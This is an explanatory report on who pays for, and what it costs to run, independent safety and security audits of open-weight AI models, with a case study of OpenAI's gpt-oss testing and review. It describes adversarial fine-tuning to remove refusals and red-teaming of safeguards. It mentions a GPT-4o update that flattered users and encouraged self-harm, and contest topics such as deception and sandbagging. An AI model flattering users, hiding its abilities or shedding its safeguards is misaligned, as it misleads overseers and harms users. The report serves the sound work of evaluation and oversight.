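# Who pays for independent security and safety audits of open-weight AI models

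## What an open-weight model is and how outsiders audit one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, such as DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Since the files are public, a university group, a rival company or a government laboratory can test the model without the developer's permission. But someone still has to pay for the computers that run the model, the people who design the tests and read the results, and the test material, which specialists have to write in fields such as biology or hacking. The developer of a closed model has to take part in any deep audit of it, so the parties can settle access and payment in one contract. An audit of an open-weight model needs no such contract. The developer, a customer, a government, a charity or the auditor may pay for it, and if nobody does, the audit does not happen.

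### Weights, source code and hosted models

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts until the output is useful. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source". In software and science, open source implies that the code, data and methods are public too. Many developers who call a release open withhold the training data or part of the code. An outsider can then run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on new data), but cannot rebuild it from scratch or look up what data it was trained on.

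A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Users reach it through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) grade outside evaluators' access to a model in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internal signals. White-box access, as they define it, covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. By that definition, an open-weight release gives an auditor only part of white-box access, because it provides the weights and architecture but usually not the training data or development documents.

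The same authors distinguish a model from a system, which is the model together with the interface, filters and data around it. Many companies can host the same open weights with different filters, so a test of the bare model does not show how any one company's product behaves.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and has over three million downloads a month. A developer can stop distributing the weights, which makes them harder to find, but existing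 copies on other people's machines keep working. Licence terms are a weak substitute for recall. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

Before an open-weight model is released, its weights are private, so outsiders need the developer's consent to test it. After release they can test it freely, but their findings can no longer stop the model from spreading. Auditors can still use those findings to warn users, inform regulators and influence the developer's next release.

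### Four checks that share a name

People use the word "audit" for very different jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits more strictly from evaluation and verification. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Verification means finding out whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which assures others that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An audit therefore needs criteria, and test scores without any are only an evaluation. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, objected to looser use of the word, saying that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude because its work on them consisted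 of informal pilots.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, such as break into a test network or plan a laboratory procedure. A success is solid evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a better prompt or a little more training may bring the ability out. Casper and colleagues note that modest fine-tuning and repeated reasoning have pushed models well beyond their advertised performance. A capability score also doesn't measure how many people will use the ability, or what they will use it for.

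Safeguard testing looks for ways past the measures meant to prevent misuse. Much of it is red-teaming, in which the tester deliberately tries to make the model fail or cause harm. Testing can find ways past a safeguard but cannot prove that it has found them all. The results also seem to depend on who does the testing. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose new defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, whereas in tests by other researchers the best defences lasted for several hundred training steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one step can use several examples, but the gap is a fair argument for having safeguards tested by people who did not design them.

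A security audit examines the code, file formats and systems around the model rather than the model itself. An auditor might look for a flaw that lets a doctored model file run a hidden program on the computer that opens it. A clean report is useful evidence about the version of the software that the auditor read, but it doesn't show whether the model would help somebody build a weapon, or whether somebody trained a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) into the weights.

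Certification is a formal statement by an accredited body that a product or management process meets a published standard. A certificate for a developer's processes can show that, as far as the assessor saw, the company assigns responsibility for risks, keeps records and reviews its decisions, but it does not show that any particular model passed a safety test. Open weights don't help the certifier, who needs the company's cooperation to get access to its documents and staff.

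A fifth job, which an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, applies across the other four. The outsider reviews how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support the conclusions. This is often cheaper than repeating the tests, but the reviewer relies largely on the developer's work to understand the model.

### What changes when the weights are public

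Auditors of closed models work under terms that the developer can largely set. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists what an agreement could contain: company-managed devices, limits on sessions, logs of the evaluator's activity, non-disclosure agreements, rules for the evaluator's own notes, and terms for revoking access. Some of these terms protect real secrets, but the paper warns that too much control over access and notes could undermine the assessment's independence. In September 2026 the leading companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this step but cautions that it may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources.

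An auditor who has downloaded a copy of the model can study it without any of these terms. They can inspect the model's internal signals as it runs, change its weights, run the same test again a year later and let a sceptic repeat it on another machine. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

Downloading a model's weights gives an auditor no view of the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should also cover a developer's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because risk comes from all of these together. They wrote their scheme for closed-weight models and say that only part of it applies to open ones, where access is less often the obstacle and the safeguards and governance processes differ. Hurel and colleagues exclude open models.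 Two of the more detailed recent proposals for outside scrutiny therefore concentrate on gaining access, which is mostly not a problem for auditors of a released open-weight model.

Developers that give away their model's weights have less incentive to pay for an audit than companies that sell access to a model. According to Brundage and colleagues, a rigorous audit finds faults before they become expensive, reassures business customers and government buyers, and may provide evidence the company can use in court. Those gains are largest for a company that sells access to its model and can repair it. A developer that gives the weights away may earn nothing when another firm hosts the model, and it cannot repair the copies already in circulation. It can also wait for others to test the model at their own expense. Many such developers still have some incentive to pay because they also sell hosting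 or services to businesses.

Auditing an open-weight model also takes more work because users can change the model after its release. Anyone who runs it on their own hardware can easily switch off the filters a host places around it. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that training built in, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have modified for that purpose. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often missed the change. A realistic audit therefore includes adversarial fine-tuning, in which the auditor trains the model further to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

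As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Such tests may be rare partly because auditing costs much more than attacking. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. But an attacker needs only one method that works, while an auditor has to try many combinations of training data, settings and techniques, and no one can afford the computing needed to try them all. Somebody must therefore decide how strong an attacker to imitate, and that decision depends largely on the budget, so a low-budget audit that finds nothing rules out only the inexpensive attacks it tried.

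### Independence and the AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the fullest attempt to define what makes an outside evaluation independent. The *Governance* page of Transluce, a nonprofit research group, describes it as a standard and checklist and dates it to 4 December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, wrote it for its own field. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR helped launch the forum.

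Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its conditions under four heads:

- **Access:** at a minimum the evaluator can put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Resources:** there is enough computing for exploratory and repeated tests, and enough time to do them thoroughly.
- **Freedom of analysis:** the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.
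- **Transparency of method:** readers can learn how the evaluator did the work.

The resources condition directly involves money. Open weights largely meet the access condition once the model is released, but they don't by themselves help meet the other three. In a joint test by the international network of AI safety institutes, for example, Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them. Singapore supplied the platform, annotation guide and scoring tools, and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues judge that Kenya's part did not meet the conditions of independent access or free analysis, even though anyone with enough computing power could have downloaded both models.

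The form of funding also affects an evaluator's independence. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls for the funded period, and compute credits (free or discounted use of models or computing) as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. In one of their cases, the Ugandan group Sunbird AI tested speech recognition using about 20 hours of graphics processor time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. They rate Sunbird's independence as high, limited by cost and by the need to renew the grant. However, Sunbird was testing models it had trained itself, so the rating concerns its independence from suppliers, not from the model's developer.

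An evaluator can also take a developer's fee and still meet much of what the field asks for. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum dated 18 September 2026, would bar frontier companies from owning or governing the organisations that evaluate them. It would also bar other significant business between the two, and any payment that depends on the findings. Those prohibitions do not cover a fixed fee for the evaluation itself.

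In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers AEF-1 far too lenient. Bak-Coleman argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires disclosure when a competitor owns the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor's control, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman adds that an evaluator may soften a report for fear of losing future access. This pressure is much weaker for a released open-weight model because the developer cannot withdraw access to the weights, but it returns if the evaluator hopes to see the next model early. The other objections apply equally to open and closed models.

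### The possible payers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which advocates reform, argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement for open-weight models, which outsiders can and do test uninvited. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which also advocates reform, describes charitable money, which has filled part of the funding gap, as unpredictable and insufficient. Several other kinds of payer besides developers and charities fund audits, and each has different reasons to pay and distorts the work in a different way.

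| Payer | Usual form of payment | Likely reason to pay | Main risk to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fees, staff time, compute credits | Trust of customers and regulators | Developer picks the auditor and the scope |
| Sponsor that relies on the software | Fee to a security firm | Its own exposure to flaws | Covers the software, leaves out the model's behaviour |
| Company with something to sell | Commissioned study or own staff | Publicity for a product | Choice of a flattering comparison |
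| Government | Public budget | National security, public protection | Political choice of targets |
| Donor | Grants | Public benefit | Short funding, donor's other interests |
| Auditor | Unpaid time, own computing | Research, reputation | Small tests, no follow-up |

Several parties can support one audit. A donor may cover the salaries while a cloud company provides free computing power, and a developer that pays no fee may still spend weeks of staff time answering an evaluator's questions.

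## What an independent evaluation costs

Computing is the only cost of an independent evaluation with well-documented prices, largely because some academic groups publish what they spend. Repeating the tests multiplies the computing cost. Prices for staff time and private test material are much harder to find.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's accounts

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of AI agents run from Princeton University. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000 in computing, or roughly $1.84 each, not counting the researchers' time. Open Philanthropy,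 Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes funded the project, and OpenAI gave credits for testing its own models.

A full pass, in which one agent works through every task in a benchmark, cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation test. Much of the variation in cost comes from the price of the model. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), against $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions, also affects the cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with another cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

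In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) later added up HAL's cost records, which by then covered 242 passes and about $46,000. Testing one agent on all the benchmarks in that analysis cost a median of roughly $800. The most expensive single pass cost $2,829, before discounts for reused text, on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark where the median was $140. The $46,000 total comes from the same records as HAL's own figure, with more entries added, and Ndzomga is one of HAL's co-authors, so it is not the independent reproduction that Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes. The Hugging Face article also reports that one agent scored 28.5% on GAIA at a cost of $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

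HAL's benchmarks are almost entirely capability tests. They don't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, whether its safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning, or whether somebody has planted a backdoor in it. HAL's accounts are therefore a fair guide to what a safety auditor would pay for computing, but they are of little use for estimating the auditor's other costs.

### A worked example: ten attempts at a cyber exercise

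The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published prices for a test closer to a safety audit. The test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For the open-weight models, the cost is $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

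The institute averages ten attempts per model. It also sets 70 shorter cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most 875 million tokens in total. The last column below shows the cost of those tokens at the same rate as the long exercise, assuming a similar mix of new and reused text. This is an upper bound because many attempts finish early.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | 70 shorter tasks, five attempts each (at most) |
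|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $850 | about $740 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $460 | about $400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $11.90 | about $10 |

At the developers' advertised prices, an outsider could put GLM-5.2 through both sets of tests for under $900 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for little more than $20. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so it may have paid a different amount. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who built the simulated network, ran the tests and read the logs.

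Open-weight models aren't always cheaper to run than closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, put the average cost of a test task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.94 for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The closed model Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.80 per task. But on the company's private set of office tasks, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

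### Repetition and longer attempts

A model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) shows how much this matters for open-weight models. It compared six pairings of a coding agent with a model, running each pairing 52 times. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, so a single run of each could easily have ranked the worst pairing above the best. Flat-rate subscriptions covered all the runs, which is one way to keep repetition affordable.

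HAL mostly ran each task once per agent. Hugging Face estimates that running each task eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Reliability tests need even more runs. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran every task five times, then tried five rewordings of the instructions, injected faults into the tools and changed the format of the data. That makes at least 12 attempts per task, counting each variation once. OpenAI and Google supplied computing credits for the study, which tested only models from those two companies and Anthropic.

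Some evaluators defend running each model only once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, does this, following an earlier benchmark on which a run could cost thousands of dollars. It argues that chance successes and failures largely cancel out over more than 300 tasks. That is reasonable for an average score, but a safety auditor often wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

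UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Kimi K3 completed the exercise "The Last Ones" in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is 10%, a single attempt would miss the ability nine times in ten, and ten attempts would miss it about 35% of the time. An auditor needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a hundred attempts. At the prices in the table, 300 attempts cost about $360 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $13,800 with GLM-5.2 and $25,500 with Claude Opus.

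Each attempt may also need to be longer than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from UK AISI, tested models with between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including the cyber tests, though the gains were weaker on others. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large token budgets. A test with a small token budget can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, and the error may grow as models improve.

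Researchers have found ways to cut these costs. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass of a common coding benchmark at several hundred dollars and proposes stopping each attempt once its outcome is predictable. UK AISI has released optstop, a free tool that AISI says stops testing where results are precise enough. Ndzomga proposes testing agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the work and largely preserves the agents' ranking.

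Ndzomga's method suits a leaderboard better than a safety audit. It predicts absolute scores much less accurately than rankings, and an auditor who checks a model against a danger threshold needs the absolute score. The filter also drops the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, and a dangerous new ability would probably first appear on those tasks.

### Hosting and fine-tuning a very large model

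The worked example assumes that another company hosts the model and charges by the token, but an auditor who wants to fine-tune the model generally needs a private copy. Runpod, which rents out computing power, allows fine-tuning of Kimi K3 on a dedicated machine but not through its shared service. With a private copy, the auditor also knows which model they are testing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed a model's weights without notice, and that resellers could serve differently compressed versions under the same name.

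Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the model needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of AMD's MI355X chips or at least sixteen of Nvidia's older B200s. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, puts the minimum at 32 for Nvidia's still older H100s. Runpod, another rental company, charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, including idle time and the roughly one hour it takes to download and load the model.

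Lambda, a third rental company, measured about 1,492 tokens a second on sixteen B200s, input and output combined. At that speed, one attempt of 100 million tokens takes 18.6 hours, and ten take 186 hours, or nearly eight days. If we assume eight B300s run at about the same speed, renting them for that long would cost roughly $13,400 at Runpod's price, nearly thirty times the $460 for GLM-5.2.

Buying the same billion tokens from a host would be cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (low) vs. GPT-5.6 Luna (max)* lists prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. With Lambda's mix of four tokens read for each one written, the total is $5,400. Both estimates are probably too high for a real cyber exercise, because an agent rereads its own history at every step and the host can store and reuse that text. Reused text costs only $0.30 per million tokens at the listed prices.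 However, renting could cost more per token than estimated, because Lambda's speed depends on 32 requests running at once and ten attempts would leave the machine partly idle.

Estimated hosting costs also depend heavily on the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.05 per million tokens on B200s and $2.86 on the older H200s, when each user receives a slow three tokens a second. An auditor with access only to older hardware could pay over fifty times as much for the same test.

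Fine-tuning adds to the cost. A common rule of thumb is that training every parameter of a model with a standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For Kimi K3 that is about 45 terabytes, which would require some twenty of the eight-chip machines and cost around $1,400 an hour in total. Cheaper methods need far less memory because they train a small set of added parameters and leave the original weights unchanged. Casper and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning attack may cost tens of dollars. That still looks too low for a model of this size, since at Runpod's price an auditor spends about $70 before the model answers its first question. Each fine-tuned version is also a new model to test. Running the ten-attempt exercise on five versions of Kimi K3 would cost about $67,000 in rental alone.

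UK AISI and CAISI, which are government bodies, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. They too faced hosting limits, and ran only a selection of their cyber tests as a result.

### Fresh test material

Public test material is free, but it becomes less useful once models can find the answers. Kapoor and colleagues recorded eight cases in which an agent found the correct answer to a benchmark question online. Public material can also be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

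A private replacement for a cyber test can be expensive. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that somebody had asked the company for a harder version of a well-known cyber benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers sell them. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

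Even at the lower price, one flaw costs more than all of HAL's computing, or more than a hundred sets of ten attempts with GLM-5.2. The flaw may lose much of its value as a test once the software's maker learns of it and publishes a fix. The price estimate comes from one company that sells evaluations, and it applies to an unusually demanding kind of test. Canal said one frontier AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself.

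Auditors can use cheaper substitutes. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A public benchmark like this is free and lets others repeat the test, but a later model's training data may include information about the flaws. An auditor can also commission a simulated network like "The Last Ones", which takes experts to build but requires no secret flaws. The auditor can spread the cost of building it over every model tested, as long as the details stay private.

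### Staff time and published fees

Setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before HAL's shared software existed, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Somebody also has to check that the results are valid. After paying for a set of runs, the HAL team discovered that one scaffold contained examples from the test itself, and had to discard those results. Tests that compare models with people also need specialists. For RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Hugging Face counts 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours.

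Very few fees for auditing a single AI model are public. The closest available figures are from government contracts, which generally cover a period of work or a whole programme. Contracts Finder (2024), the British government's register of contracts, lists £160,750 for security red-teaming of models with human experts from February to May 2024. A second notice (Contracts Finder, 2024) lists £293,151 for twelve weeks of cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice for UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute.

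The larger contracts are even harder to convert into a price per model. Contracts Finder (2025) records £2.3 million for administering an evaluation fund for UK AISI over about five months, and Find a Tender, the register for larger British contracts, lists a £5 million notice for research and evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the European Commission's AI Office set aside €9.08 million for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The first of its six lots, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, went to a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* explains that this lot pays for threat models and new benchmarks as well as assessments of models.

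Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, with more access and deeper checks at each level, and estimate what a complete audit would cost at each. They describe the estimates as highly uncertain. A first-level audit lasting several weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second level might cost $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. These audits also examine the company, so testing only the downloaded weights should cost less. But a few months of specialist work can still approach the first-level price, judging by the two smaller British contracts, which were worth roughly $200,000 and $370,000 at the time. Renting hardware for ten attempts with Kimi K3 would add less than 5% to a $300,000 audit.

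## OpenAI's gpt-oss: the developer pays for the tests and outsiders review them

OpenAI paid for most of the testing of its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and asked outsiders to check its method. Before the release on 5 August 2025, its staff retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and three outside parties commented on how they did this. On release day OpenAI also opened a public contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new faults in the smaller model.

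The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Chief executive Sam Altman announced them in March 2025, but in July the company postponed them indefinitely over safety concerns.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

Developers of earlier open-weight models typically reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this covers only the released version, which a determined attacker would retrain. The five researchers, all at OpenAI, set out to act as the attacker themselves.

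Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial fine-tuning could push gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the model with other open-weight models to see whether the release would add to what an attacker could already download. This comparison mattered more to OpenAI than in earlier releases because it could not withdraw the weights. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left that out because the model was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap.

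Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but who cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The attacker in Casper and colleagues' estimate spends only tens of dollars. Wallace and colleagues do not report what the study cost OpenAI.

The researchers first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them but still had its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They used OpenAI's in-house training software and did not release either version.

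### What the tests found

In biology, the researchers compared the models with people with doctorates in relevant fields. The table combines results from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their safety tests.

| Test | Task | Experts' score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Every model scored below 42% |
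| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Every model scored below 36.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Every model scored above 63%, none above 80% |
| Long-form questions | Written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the experts |

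The fine-tuned model therefore had extensive knowledge but was worse than the experts at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI had already placed o3, a closed model, below High.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. On professional-level hacking exercises, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Many of the failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. OpenAI had the resources to repeat these tests many times, with 16 attempts at each exercise and 30 at each network.

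The comparison with other open-weight models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored clearly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking on TroubleshootingBench. It was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA, level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, and within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so an attacker could probably get more out of them than the test showed, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk.

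However, part of that conclusion, that the newest open-weight models had caught up, rests on OpenAI's own comparison. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new biotechnology, ran its own biology tests for OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself.

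Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing each release only with its rivals could miss a series of small increases across releases that together reach a dangerous level. They list reasons their tests may have understated the model's full ability, including small training sets, simple tools and no further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

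### What the reviewers saw and changed

OpenAI asked three parties to review the fine-tuning method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has published tests of how well models exploit software flaws. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers. The results they saw came from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' comments into account.

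METR (2025) published its account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. METR's job was to examine how OpenAI did the tests, and it did not repeat them or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines for recommendations had also invited suggestions for safeguards.

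The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. Some of the changes were substantial:

- It added training data on spotting errors in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model was furthest behind the experts.
- It built a new test of that skill from procedures that were not available online.
- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability.
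- It stated its assumptions about the attacker's money, skill and data more clearly.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts at every test and pick the best. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected a full rerun to add little. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA measured something its other tests did not. The third was to estimate how far an open-weight model could supply answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would show little. None of the three is on METR's list of urgent items, so they presumably came from SecureBio or Kang.

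METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from a request for clear risk criteria, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI followed five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out more of the model's ability, but only two of the six for additional tests.

The request for clear criteria was probably the most important. o3 had already beaten the experts on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification could depend largely on that test and the score OpenAI required. METR asked what would count as High. OpenAI first described a holistic judgement and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.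 Outsiders could check whether the tests were sound but not whether the results justified the classification, so this was not an audit in the strict sense.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. The passage was about the risk thresholds, which METR criticized most.

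### Who paid for the review

OpenAI paid for the fine-tuning and its own tests. Whether it paid the three outside reviewers is less clear. Neither the model card nor METR's account mentions a fee for any of them, and OpenAI says only that it "engaged" them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so its donors paid for its staff to help check a commercial product. METR says it does use free tokens from AI companies, but these probably mattered little here because its work consisted of reading documents and questioning researchers.

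OpenAI probably spent far more than METR. It had to supply the computing power, specialist data and training staff, while METR mainly had to supply expert time.

### The $500,000 challenge

The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, from 5 to 26 August 2025. It covered only gpt-oss-20b. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this model runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, so entrants did not need expensive hardware. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) invited each team to submit up to five faults that nobody had reported before. Entrants could study the weights but not change them, which ruled out the fine-tuning attacks that OpenAI had studied in the larger model.

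The suggested topics included deception, sabotage, data leaks, unsafe tool use and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Judges scored each fault from 0 to 10 on severity, novelty, the quality of the method, how many people it could affect and how easily others could reproduce it. They also marked the clarity of the report. Three of the seven judges came from OpenAI. The others were Joseph Bloom of UK AISI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Samuel Marks of the rival developer Anthropic, and the researcher Neel Nanda.

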